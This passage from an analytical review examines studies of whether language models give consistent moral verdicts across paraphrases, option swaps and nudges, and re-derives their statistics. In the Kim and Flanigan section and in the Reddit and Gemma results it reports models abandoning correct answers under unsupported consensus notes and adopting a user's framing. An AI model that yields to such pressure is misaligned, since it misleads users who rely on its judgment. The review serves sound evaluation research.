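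The size of the gain is uncertain because the baseline of 0.438 looks wrong. In the main results, 0.438 is GPT-4's score on rules of thumb, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.478. The other three baseline scores in this experiment match GPT-3.5 Turbo's main results to three decimal places. If 0.478 is the right figure, the gain shrinks from 0.110 to 0.070. The matches also suggest that the team reused the baseline from the main run. If so, the two conditions used different sets of questions, and some of the difference in scores could come from the handpicking.

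Even a clean gain in consistency would be easy to explain, because every paraphrase of a question came with the same added sentence. This gave the answers more in common from the start, and a model that just repeats the supplied rule will look very consistent. The experiment didn't test whether the answers got better. A bad rule might well have raised the score too, producing consistent but wrong advice. Bonagiri and colleagues call the method naive and don't recommend it for building morally aligned systems.

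### Nine models and two benchmarks

The moral questions have no answer key, so the team turned to two benchmarks that do. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. HellaSwag gives the start of a scene and four possible continuations, of which only one makes sense, and the team used a sample of 1,000 items. They left out the two OpenAI models, which reduced the comparison to nine:

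| Model | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | SaGE on TruthfulQA | Accuracy on HellaSwag | SaGE on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opt-125m | 0.357 | 0.258 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| opt-1.3b | 0.260 | 0.258 | 0.537 | 0.162 |
| opt-2.7b | 0.374 | 0.282 | 0.614 | 0.151 |
| opt-6.7b | 0.351 | 0.285 | 0.687 | 0.156 |
| opt-13b | 0.341 | 0.315 | 0.712 | 0.146 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.567 | 0.421 | 0.756 | 0.529 |
| falcon-7b | 0.343 | 0.577 | 0.781 | 0.289 |
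| Llama-2-7b | 0.388 | 0.452 | 0.786 | 0.563 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.374 | 0.559 | 0.819 | 0.520 |

Bonagiri and colleagues plotted these figures, saw "no significant correlation", and concluded that accuracy and consistency are two different problems. They reported no correlation coefficients, so all the coefficients, intervals and power figures below are new calculations from the published scores.

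Pearson's correlation between SaGE and accuracy is 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.62 on HellaSwag. Neither is close to zero, and 0.62 would count as a strong relation in most fields. It fails to reach significance only because there are so few models. The usual test computes

$$t=\frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}},$$

and with $n=9$ models, $t$ must exceed 2.36 to be significant at the 5% level. That requires a correlation above about 0.67.

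Nine models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The standard method for computing a confidence interval transforms the correlation $r$ into $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of models. For HellaSwag, $z$ is 0.73 and the standard error is 0.41, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from −0.07 to 1.53, which corresponds to correlations from −0.07 to 0.91. For TruthfulQA, the interval for the correlation runs from −0.47 to 0.80. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the method treats the models as independent and five of the nine come from one family.

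With nine models, the study had about a 12% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 and a 40% chance of detecting one of 0.6. That chance, called statistical power, reaches the conventional target of 80% only if the true correlation is about 0.82. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 85 models.

The experiment did not demonstrate a link between consistency and accuracy, but it did not rule one out either. To show that the two are unrelated, a study has to exclude every correlation large enough to matter. Even if the observed correlation were exactly zero, a study would need about 97 models to narrow the 95% confidence interval to between −0.2 and 0.2.

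The result also depends heavily on individual models. Without opt-125m, the smallest model in the study, the HellaSwag correlation rises to 0.74, above the 0.71 needed for significance with eight models.

### Two groups of models

This doesn't make the 0.62 on HellaSwag evidence for a link, because most of it comes from the difference between two groups of models. The five OPT models are base models, which have only learned to predict text. The other four, judging by their full names in the main results, had further training to follow instructions or hold a conversation. On HellaSwag, this second group has higher average SaGE scores (0.475 against 0.156) and higher average accuracy (0.786 against 0.573).

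Within the groups, the relation disappears or reverses. From the smallest OPT model to the largest, accuracy more than doubles, from 0.313 to 0.712, while SaGE falls from 0.164 to 0.146. The correlation among the five OPT models is −0.81, though the drop in SaGE is tiny. Among the other four models, it is 0.08. Subtracting each group's average before correlating all nine models lowers the correlation from 0.62 to −0.04.

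One would expect this pattern if fine-tuning made models more consistent and accuracy had no effect on consistency. But the groups also differ in other ways, including who built the models and what data they learned from, and nine models are too few to separate these explanations. Such corrections are also unstable. On TruthfulQA, the same subtraction changes 0.28 to −0.62, mostly because Mistral-7B has by far the highest accuracy but the lowest SaGE score in its group.

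It is also unclear which models the accuracy figures describe. The benchmark table drops the "chat" and "instruct" labels, and the paper doesn't explain how the team obtained the figures. If they describe the base versions, four of the nine rows pair one model's consistency with another model's accuracy.

### What the two benchmarks can measure

Neither benchmark is well suited to testing whether consistency and accuracy are related. On TruthfulQA, eight of the nine accuracies lie between 0.26 and 0.39, which leaves little variation to correlate with consistency. Its questions also tend to elicit the same wrong answers repeatedly, which can make the correlation negative.

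HellaSwag has a different problem because accuracy there means picking the one sensible continuation out of four, while SaGE compares free text. A scene can continue sensibly in many ways, and that variety lowers the SaGE score. This may be why the OPT models score only about 0.15 on HellaSwag but 0.25 to 0.32 on moral questions.

The team didn't correlate moral consistency with benchmark accuracy, though it had both scores for the same nine models and this comparison is the closest to the paper's subject. Consistency on rules of thumb has a correlation of 0.24 with TruthfulQA accuracy and 0.75 with HellaSwag accuracy. The HellaSwag correlation is significant on its own (p is about 0.02), with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.94. Among the OPT models it is 0.90, whereas the earlier correlation had the opposite sign, because moral SaGE rises with model size while SaGE on HellaSwag falls.

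This correlation doesn't establish a link either. It is one of four that someone could pick after seeing the data, and it isn't significant at a threshold that allows for four attempts (0.0125). Subtracting the group averages lowers it to 0.39. Still, the paper's data fit a positive relation between moral consistency and benchmark performance at least as well as they fit independence.

In the same tables, SaGE scores on moral questions and on TruthfulQA correlate at 0.997 across the nine models, and a model's two scores never differ by more than 0.02. Consistency may be a stable trait that hardly depends on the subject, or SaGE may mostly measure how uniformly a model writes on any topic. If the second explanation is right, the experiment compared accuracy with a feature of writing style, and a weak correlation would be little evidence about whether consistent moral judgments are good ones.

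### How the claim became stronger

The paper, slides and thesis word the finding differently. The paper's introduction says that accuracy and consistency are "not directly related", which is cautious enough, but its abstract and conclusion call them independent. The slides say that accuracy on benchmarks "does not correlate with consistency". In the thesis a year later, Bonagiri calls consistency "orthogonal to accuracy" and the two "fundamentally independent dimensions" of performance. The evidence from SaGE is the same table of nine models in each case.

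The thesis similarly claims that consistency doesn't improve predictably as models get larger. Its main example is GPT-3.5 Turbo being more consistent than GPT-4, the pair whose scores changed places between versions. It mentions the steady rise among the OPT models only as a pattern that doesn't hold in every model family.

The thesis adds experiments on logic puzzles whose premises contradict common knowledge, such as that pigs are birds. Eleven models did 27% worse on these puzzles than on ones with believable premises. When the prompt first asked the model whether the premises were true, the gap shrank to 11% and overall accuracy rose by 7.5%. Bonagiri presents this as a case where consistency and accuracy improve together, which seems to conflict with the claim that they are independent. But "consistency" here is the difference between two accuracy scores, so a change in it can't show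 whether a model that keeps its verdict across paraphrases is more often right. Testing that requires many more models and benchmarks that score the same answers for both consistency and accuracy, which some later studies have.

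## Do more consistent models score higher in later and larger tests?

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* measures consistency and accuracy on the same questions. It is a much larger test than the SaGE comparison, covering 34 models and six multiple-choice benchmarks with almost 53,000 questions in total. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of nearly every question, and each model answered both the original and the paraphrases. The researchers kept the answer options in their original order. They also always took the model's most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain why an answer changed between versions.

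A model counts as consistent on a question only if it picks the same option all six times, which is stricter than pairwise agreement. The models were still consistent on about 70% to 85% of questions on average, depending on the benchmark. The researchers hadn't yet checked the paraphrases by hand, so some of the inconsistency may come from rewordings that changed the question.

### Opposite trends in smaller and larger models

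Consistency and accuracy have a correlation of −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters and 0.79 among larger models. Plotted together, the models form a U, with consistent but inaccurate models on the left and consistent, accurate ones on the right.

Pooling small and large models can hide the trend in each group. Suppose three small models have accuracies of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and consistencies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while three large ones have accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and consistencies of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The correlation is −1 among the small models, 1 among the large ones and 0 across all six. But size alone doesn't determine the sign of the correlation, since all nine models in the SaGE comparison would count as small here and their correlations were positive.

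The negative correlation probably comes mostly from a few models that weren't really answering the questions. The paper suggests that weak models repeat themselves because they hardly understand the wording, but it doesn't explain why the most consistent models are also the most often wrong. A simpler explanation is that some models always picked the same option number, which would make them perfectly consistent however often they were wrong. This would also explain why six of the smaller models have almost identical scores on every benchmark. For example, bloom-560m and falcon-7b-instruct, which have little in common, both score 0.22 on ARC-C (science questions), 0.25 on HellaSwag, 0.23 on MMLU and 0.27 on OpenBookQA (also science).

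Six models like this are enough to produce the reported trend. Suppose they are perfectly consistent, and the other 19 or so smaller models have an average consistency of 0.75, a standard deviation of 0.10 and no relation between consistency and accuracy. With these invented consistency figures and the published accuracies, the correlation across the whole group is about −0.6. So the reported −0.51 doesn't show that consistency goes with lower accuracy in small models that do engage with the questions.

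The correlation of 0.79 among larger models partly reflects differences between benchmarks, because easy benchmarks produce answers that are both consistent and correct. Each point in the plot is one model on one benchmark, so the eight open models in this group supply 48 points that aren't independent. About 65% of the variance in their accuracy is between benchmarks, not between models. Mistral Large, the most accurate model overall, scored 0.94 on SciQ, a set of science questions, but only 0.74 on RACE, a reading test on which models were also less consistent. Computing the correlation within each benchmark would show how much of it comes from differences between models. Some positive correlation is likely for arithmetical reasons alone.

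Even in capable models, a change that raises accuracy can lower consistency. When researchers had models reason step by step five times and took a majority vote of the answers, accuracy typically rose by less than 3% among the models that could do this reliably. Consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%.

Paraphrasing the questions changed the models' rankings little, with a rank correlation above 0.9 between the original and paraphrased versions of every benchmark. Most models did lose some accuracy. These losses tended to be more common on older benchmarks, perhaps because models had seen the original questions in training.

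Three of the benchmarks test science, and the others test reading, everyday situations and academic subjects, so most of the questions are not about morality. MMLU includes a set called Moral Scenarios, but it is one of 57 subjects.

### Pressure toward right and wrong answers

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models on both factual and moral questions. They took 1,000 factual questions from TruthfulQA and MMLU and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, and gave every question two options. They then tried to change the models' answers by adding a note that experts or a majority of respondents favoured one option. The notes gave no reasons. Their measure, compliance asymmetry, works as follows:

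1. Ask each question without a note and compare the answer with the key.
2. If the answer is right, ask again with a note backing the wrong option. The share of right answers that the model abandons is the harmful compliance rate (HCR).
3. If the answer is wrong, ask again with a note backing the right option. The share of wrong answers that the model abandons is the beneficial compliance rate (BCR).
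4. Divide the second rate by the first: $A=\mathrm{BCR}/\mathrm{HCR}$.

In both cases the note contradicts the model's first answer, so an $A$ above 1 means that the model abandons wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. GPT-4o abandoned 20.9% of its wrong factual answers and 6.4% of its right ones, so its $A$ is 3.26.

With strongly worded notes, the average $A$ was 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. Three models with ratios above 2 raise the factual average a lot, while three others had ratios below 1. Dividing the average rates instead (40.2% by 31.8%) gives 1.26.

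The table shows all nine models. "Kept" is the percentage of first answers that survived a contradicting note, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Factual accuracy (%) | Factual kept (%) | Factual A | Moral accuracy (%) | Moral kept (%) | Moral A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 91 | 3.26 | 48.6 | 86 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.6 | 89 | 2.43 | 49.4 | 89 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 63 | 1.43 | 47.9 | 35 | 0.92 |
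| Mistral-24B | 74.3 | 67 | 2.25 | 49.8 | 54 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.8 | 75 | 0.85 | 49.7 | 62 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.2 | 73 | 0.75 | 50.1 | 56 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2 | 48 | 1.32 | 50.3 | 63 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8 | 58 | 0.97 | 52.1 | 35 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.0 | 31 | 1.05 | 53.4 | 88 | 1.11 |

On factual questions, models that kept more of their answers tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.89 across the nine models. About 75% of the answers that models kept were right, compared with 61% of those they abandoned. On moral questions, the correlation between models was 0.14, and about 50% of answers were right whether the models kept them or not. Taken at face value, this suggests that the moral answers models keep are no more likely to match the answer key than those they abandon.

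But the moral half of the experiment has a serious problem. The models' accuracy on the ETHICS questions was about 50%, which is what guessing would give. Other studies report much higher scores on the same benchmark. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reports accuracies from 86% to 96% for five models on short ETHICS items in English. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B had weighted F1 scores (a measure similar to accuracy) of 0.64 and 0.69 on two parts of ETHICS in English. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, the same model's accuracy was 50.3%.

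An $A$ near 1 is expected when accuracy is at chance. If coin tosses had decided the answer key, the answers marked right and wrong would both be random samples of the model's answers. The model would therefore change both at about the same rate, and $A$ would be close to 1 even if the model had excellent moral judgment.

Kim and Flanigan also checked whether ambiguous questions explain the result. They kept only questions on which at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer. The average $A$ was then 1.77 on factual questions and 0.94 on moral ones, and they conclude that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. However, their published counts imply that the models matched the key on only 51% of the moral answers in this subset, compared with 78% of the factual ones. Since people largely agreed on the ETHICS questions, it would be very strange for models to agree with one another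 and still match the human label only half the time. A fault in converting the questions or labels to the two-option format seems more likely, although the paper's description doesn't settle this. The 1.04 can't count as evidence about moral judgment until someone repeats the experiment with moral questions that the models answer well above chance.

Prompts that made the models firmer didn't make them more selective on moral questions. When Kim and Flanigan told the models not to conform to outside consensus without evidence, HCR on moral questions fell from 37.1% to 16.3% and BCR fell from 36.8% to 17.2%. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before answering raised both to about 51%. The same doubt about the answer key applies here.

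Nudging is also a different test from paraphrasing. Changing a verdict after a paraphrase is plainly inconsistent, because the paraphrase adds no information. A note about expert opinion does add information, and deferring to experts on a hard question isn't necessarily inconsistent. A model can also do well on one test and badly on the other. In the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the models with the steadiest answers to repeated questions were, if anything, more easily swayed by persuasive additions.

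### Models with both a consistency score and an ethics score

Studies rarely publish a consistency score and an ethics score for the same models. *TrolleyBench* tests whether four models contradict themselves when a dilemma comes with clarifying or conflicting follow-up questions, and reports "middling levels of ethical consistency". Both of its metrics measure consistency, so they can't show whether the more consistent models give better answers. MINT Lab's review of the field, *Language Model Moral Competence*, notes that on MoralBench, a benchmark based on a psychological theory of moral values, models that do well at agreeing or disagreeing with single statements often struggle to choose between two. This is a kind of inconsistency between question formats, but the comparison doesn't test whether models answer paraphrased questions consistently.

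Besides Kim and Flanigan's study of nine models, two studies report both consistency and ethics scores. *LLM Ethics Benchmark* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' answers to a moral questionnaire with average human ratings. It also scored "value consistency", which is how similar a model's ratings are on related questions. *Consistency Is Not Validity* tested Google's small Gemma-4 4B model before and after training it to argue better about moral dilemmas. It measured consistency as the share of verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that stayed the same when the options were reversed, and its ethics score was accuracy on the fables in MORABLES.

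| Study | Model | Consistency (%) | Ethics score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.5 | 91.2 |
| Jiao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 87.6 | 89.7 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.9 | 88.2 |
| Jiao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (70B) | 72.8 | 78.3 |
| *Consistency Is Not Validity* | Gemma-4 4B before training | 85.7 | 56.5 |
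| *Consistency Is Not Validity* | Gemma-4 4B after training | 93.4 | 53.4 |

The two studies reach opposite results. Across the five models that Jiao and colleagues tested, the two scores correlate at 0.99, and still at 0.96 without Llama, the lowest scorer. Part of this correlation may come from how the scores are measured, because if people rate two related questions alike, a model that stays close to the human averages will rate them alike too. Five models are also too few to tell whether consistency matters in itself or whether the better models simply do better on everything.

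The Gemma comparison avoids that second problem because it follows a single model. In training, the model wrote competing arguments about dilemmas from classic novels and was rewarded for the ones it judged best. Afterwards, reversing the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts, down from 14.3%, but its accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.8). Its tendency to side with whoever tells the story hardly changed (45.3% before training, 44.0% after). The training also made its advice more direct and less hedged, so the extra consistency may not have caused the drop in accuracy. Still, the result shows that training can make a model's verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate.

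Prompting also had mixed results. Four carefully chosen worked examples cut the untrained model's order flips to 2.1% and the rate at which it sided with the narrator to 26.8%, but they raised the rate at which it accepted the user's framing from 5.2% to 29.0% of posts.

The paper also compares how well the small Gemma model and a 31-billion-parameter one judge which of two arguments people had rated higher. Each model saw every pair in both orders. The small model failed to pick the same argument both times in 33.5% of pairs, and the large model in 10.7%. On the remaining pairs, their accuracy was similar (78.5% and 80.4%), and the paper concludes that size mainly improves consistency. But these accuracy figures exclude every pair on which a model was inconsistent. A model that picks a different argument in each order is right once out of two, so each of those pairs can count as half right.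 Accuracy over all pairs is then about 69% for the small model and 77% for the large one. Here the more consistent model is also clearly more accurate, though the task is judging arguments, not giving moral verdicts.

The comparison may be harder with newer models, because paraphrase scores as close together as those in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* leave almost no variation to correlate with accuracy. The most useful study would reword ETHICS questions and score dozens of models on both consistency and accuracy, but it doesn't seem to exist yet.

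### Do general benchmarks predict moral reasoning?

*MoReBench* (2025) suggests that models that do well on general benchmarks don't also do well on moral ones. If so, the link between consistency and accuracy among larger models matters less for moral questions. The benchmark grades the reasoning behind a moral decision instead of the decision. For 1,000 scenarios, experts, mostly with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria, such as whether a response identifies a particular trade-off. Another model checks which criteria a response meets.

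MoReBench's grading is designed not to favor any verdict. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions to the same 30 dilemmas, the average scores were 0.53 and 0.55. A model could therefore reverse its verdict when a dilemma is paraphrased and keep the same score, as long as it argued equally well both times, so MoReBench scores don't show how consistent a model is.

The researchers compared the scores with four general measures: Chatbot Arena (user preference), Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge), AIME 25 (mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, which the paper calls negligible. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), a shorter account published by Scale AI, goes further and calls moral reasoning a distinct capability.

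Like the SaGE claim, that conclusion rests on few models. MoReBench lists results for 14, and at that sample size a correlation of 0.216 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.36 to 0.67, so a fairly strong relation is still possible.

The results also depend on how much a model writes. The main analysis grades "thinking traces", the notes a model produces before its final answer, and a longer trace has more chances to meet a criterion. The benchmark therefore has a second score, which divides the first by the average length in thousands of characters. This correction put each family's largest model first in four of the five model families compared, up from none on the uncorrected score. For many commercial models, the trace is only a summary of the model's reasoning, which makes comparisons between companies even less reliable.

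Results differ on benchmarks that score the verdict. In *One Model, Many Morals*, English scores on the same two parts of ETHICS rise with size in the Llama family, from 0.57 and 0.60 for a 3-billion-parameter model to 0.87 on both for a 70-billion-parameter one. Scores for the four Qwen3.5 models also rise with size, from 0.59 and 0.56 to 0.93 and 0.87. General ability therefore seems to help a model match widely shared moral verdicts, even if it doesn't predict how many of the experts' criteria its reasoning will meet.

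## Are models more consistent on questions where people agree?

Models generally change their verdicts less often when the better action is obvious to people than when a dilemma is hard. This is the field's best-supported finding about what moral consistency is related to. But much of the evidence compares scenarios that researchers designed to be easy with ones they designed to be hard, and only Russo and colleagues counted how people split on each dilemma.

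### Clear and ambiguous scenarios

Scherrer and colleagues based their survey on MoralChoice, a dataset of 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios. (The paper gives the total as 1,767, but the two sets add up to 1,367.) Each scenario offers two actions, at least one of which breaks a rule of common morality, such as "do not kill" or "do not break your promises".

For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios in which one action is clearly worse, such as one where a driver can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit him. The team removed duplicates, had three annotators judge each remaining scenario, and dropped those that the majority found ambiguous. For the high-ambiguity set, the team wrote 100 dilemmas by hand, had an older OpenAI model produce 2,000 more like them, and discarded duplicates and incoherent ones. In one dilemma, a terminally ill mother in constant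 pain asks you to help her die. The team designed these dilemmas to be ambiguous, but nobody measured how much people disagree about them.

The survey measures separately how much a model's answers vary within one question form and between forms. Let $p_z$ be the model's probabilities for the two actions under question form $z$, and let $\bar p$ be their average over the six forms. The total uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

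$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{z}H(p_z)+\mathrm{JSD}.$$

Here $H$ is normalised entropy. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within a question form. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the answer distributions differ between forms. The survey's consistency score is 1 minus this divergence.

In low-ambiguity scenarios, most models put most of their probability on the action people preferred, while in high-ambiguity scenarios most were unsure. The consistency score was nearly the same for both sets, so most of the extra uncertainty was within individual question forms rather than between them.

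Seven models still had a clear preference in most of the ambiguous scenarios. Their average entropy was 0.7, about that of an 80–20 split. Four of them (GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2) also tended to prefer the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. All four strongly preferred refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on human preferences gave these models leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases. If so, a consistent answer to a contested question may reflect how a developer trained the model rather than agreement among people.

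### Swapping the options

In 2024, Zhou, Guo and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, put the same scenarios to twelve models, ten of them open. Each model chose between two actions labelled A and B, then chose again after one of three swaps:

- **Context Swap** exchanges the two actions and leaves the labels where they are.
- **Option Swap** exchanges the labels and leaves the actions where they are.
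- **Full Swap** exchanges the whole lines, so each action keeps its label but changes position.

The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model picks the same action before and after the swap. Using three swaps helps reveal models that choose by position or label instead of by content:

| What the model does | Context Swap | Option Swap | Full Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same action | 100 | 100 | 100 |
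| Always picks the first line | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always picks label A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Average consistency was 84.8% on low-ambiguity scenarios and 60.7% on high-ambiguity ones. These figures appear to include a correction for the two biases, since the uncorrected scores in the paper average 85.2% and 61.7%. The size of the drop depends heavily on the swap (averages calculated from the published scores):

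| Swap | Low ambiguity (%) | High ambiguity (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context Swap | 86.5 | 51.6 | 35.0 |
| Option Swap | 84.5 | 58.3 | 26.2 |
| Full Swap | 84.5 | 75.4 | 9.1 |

Under the Context Swap, all twelve models were less consistent on the ambiguous scenarios. The drop ranged from 12 points for Mixtral-8x7B to 67 for Llama-2-70b. The drop was smaller under the Full Swap because a preference for one label raises the Full Swap score. Llama-2-13b tended to pick B when the scenario was ambiguous, and its Full Swap score rose from 32.5% to 90.0%. But its Context Swap score on the same scenarios was 18.7%, far below the 50% expected from random answers.

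Changing the letters that label the options can reverse the result. With the labels A and B, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 78.3% on clear scenarios and 53.9% on ambiguous ones. With C and D, it averaged 43.0% and 68.8%. When Zhou and colleagues removed the labels and asked the model to repeat its preferred action, the scores were 96.9% and 71.6%. This last test is the most convincing because a 25-point gap remained without labels, but it covers only one model.

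The correction for bias is less convincing. It estimates the two biases from how much a model's scores differ between swaps, then multiplies each score by $1-0.1D$, where $D$ adds or subtracts the biases depending on the swap. As printed, the signs are reversed. For example, a habit of picking the first line inflates the Option Swap score, and the formula raises that score further. The correction works more like a small penalty for biased models than an estimate of how they would behave without bias, and it changes the two averages by about a point or less.

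Zhou and colleagues also report a low correlation between consistency and parameter count. For example, Llama-2-7b scored higher than Llama-2-70b, which is ten times larger. On clear scenarios, this order also depends on the letters. Averaged over the three swaps, the smaller model scores 85.0% to the larger model's 76.8% with A and B, but 70.8% to 74.9% with C and D.

Ambiguity made a large difference here but barely affected the consistency score in the original survey, probably because the survey compared probabilities, while Zhou and colleagues compared only the model's top answer. Suppose a model gives one action a probability of 0.55 in the first order and 0.45 in the second. The survey's formula would score this at 0.99, almost perfect consistency, but the model fails the swap test because its top answer has changed. A model that goes from 0.95 to 0.85 scores slightly lower on the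 survey's formula (0.98) but passes the swap test. Ambiguous questions bring models closer to an even split, where a slight preference for a label or position is enough to change the top answer.

This also matters for deciding whether an inconsistent answer reflects a flaw in the model. A model that gives each action about even odds in every order may be reflecting the difficulty of the question, but one that strongly favours a different action when the order changes is responding to the layout. Zhou and colleagues argue that stable answers are especially important where neither action is right, because inconsistent advice can push users towards different decisions.

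Confidence seems to be related to consistency when comparing questions, but not when comparing models. Models were generally both more confident and more consistent on the clear scenarios. Across the ten open models, however, average confidence explained less than 1% of the variation in consistency. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had low confidence on both sets of scenarios but was among the more consistent models.

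### Which Reddit verdicts flip?

The swap tests use short scenarios with two options. The Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva used longer dilemmas. Of all the edits to the stories, retelling them in the third person flipped the most verdicts (27.3%). Flip rates also varied widely with the verdict that the model gave at first:

| First verdict | Verdicts that flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| Other party at fault | 8.9 |
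| Narrator at fault | 29.8 |
| Everyone at fault | 50.6 |
| No one at fault | 54.0 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this as a sign that the fragile verdicts occur in morally ambiguous cases. In one example that fits this reading well, a man questions his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, and she feels judged. Three of the four models first said that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

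But the table groups results by the models' own verdicts rather than the Reddit crowd's, so it doesn't directly show how consistency varies with human agreement. Rare verdicts can also have high flip rates simply because they are rare. Suppose a model first answers "other party at fault" 500 times and "no one at fault" 50 times, and after an edit 25 verdicts switch in each direction. The flip rate is then 5% for the common verdict and 50% for the rare one. In the study, "other party at fault" made up 55.6% of first verdicts, and the flips caused by surface edits were largely balanced in direction.

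The published rates for each category also don't match the paper's overall rate of 12.4%. If 55.6% of verdicts flipped 8.9% of the time and the rest flipped at least 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be at least 18%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the rate for "no one at fault" as 30.2% instead of 54.0%, which is easier to reconcile with the overall rate. The order of the categories is probably right, but the sixfold difference between the top and bottom rows may be too large.

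The study also found that models' judgments flipped more often on dilemmas with higher entropy. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. Squaring these shows that entropy accounts for 5% to 24% of the variation in flip rates.

Even this relation between entropy and flips is partly built in, because every edited prompt is also a new run. For a dilemma with a normalised entropy of 0.05, the study's statistical model predicts that 15% to 25% of verdicts will flip when the prompt is edited. At an entropy of 0.4, it predicts 35% to 55%. But two runs on identical text would disagree about 2% to 3% of the time at the lower entropy and 28% to 46% at the higher one, depending on how many verdicts the model alternates between. Variation between runs could therefore explain the whole rise in flips. Entropy does identify questions on which a model's verdicts vary, but the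 flips add little independent evidence that these questions are especially sensitive to wording.

Comparing models gives better evidence that the questions themselves matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave 1,200 of the original and edited dilemmas to models that reason before answering, and looked for places where the models rechecked or reconsidered a conclusion in their written reasoning. When one model did this on a dilemma, the others did too 85.2% of the time. Models agreed on the verdict in only 24.6% of dilemmas with a lot of rechecking, compared with 81.7% of those with little. The same dilemmas thus tend to be difficult for different models. Testing whether they are also difficult for people requires human judgments of each dilemma.

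### Dilemmas sorted by human agreement

Russo and colleagues collected about 32 human verdicts on each dilemma and sorted the dilemmas into five equal groups by consensus, the share of people who gave the majority verdict. Consensus runs from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (everyone agrees).

The models' share of "acceptable" answers was close to people's when consensus was above 0.9, but the gap widened as consensus fell. Near an even split, the gap reached about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for a panel that drew its answers from several models. Even the best models often stuck to one verdict on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

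Russo and colleagues report the distance between models and people, not consistency, but near an even split the first gives a rough estimate of the second. If people are split exactly 50–50, a model with a gap of $\Delta$ gives its more common verdict with probability $0.5+\Delta$. The chance that two of its verdicts match is then

$$C=0.5+2\Delta^2.$$

A gap of 0.34 corresponds to an 84–16 split and a consistency of about 0.73, well above the 0.50 of a coin toss. If the gap varies between dilemmas, average consistency is higher. The split is close to the 80–20 that Scherrer and colleagues found among the more decided models in their survey. On dilemmas that divide people, models are less consistent than they are on other dilemmas, but much more consistent than people are with one another.

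Models also give less varied reasons than people do. The ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values mentioned in models' explanations but only 35.2% of those in people's. The difference was greatest on the contested dilemmas. A model that keeps citing the same few values will probably keep reaching the same verdict, which may explain some of this stability.

Russo and colleagues then tried to bring the models closer to people by putting different sets of values into the prompt, sampled from those that people cite on the topic. The gap on low-consensus dilemmas fell from 0.31 to 0.05. By the formula above, a model that matches people this closely would be almost as inconsistent as a coin toss on an evenly split question. The reported gap is surprisingly small, because with 32 verdicts per dilemma, even a model whose odds matched people's exactly would miss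 an even split by about 0.07 on average, by chance.

### How the mix of questions changes the score

An unstable verdict may therefore be a sign of a contested question rather than a poor model. The averages from Zhou and colleagues give an idea of how strong a sign it is. Suppose half of all questions are clear and half are ambiguous, and models change their answers to 15.2% of the clear ones and 39.3% of the ambiguous ones. If an answer changes, the probability that the question was ambiguous rises from 50% to

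$$\frac{39.3}{39.3+15.2}\approx 72\%.$$

If the answer stays the same, the probability that the question is ambiguous falls only to 42%. So a changed answer is moderate evidence that a question is ambiguous, but an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that people agree.

It also follows that a model's average consistency depends on which questions the researcher asks. If a share $w$ of the questions is clear, the average is

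$$C=w\,C_{\text{clear}}+(1-w)\,C_{\text{ambiguous}}.$$

Under the Context Swap, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 90.8% on clear scenarios and 40.9% on ambiguous ones, and Google's Gemma-7b scored 81.2% and 60.9%. Which of them comes out as the more consistent model depends entirely on $w$:

| Share of clear scenarios | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Gemma-7b (%) | More consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.8 | 79.2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
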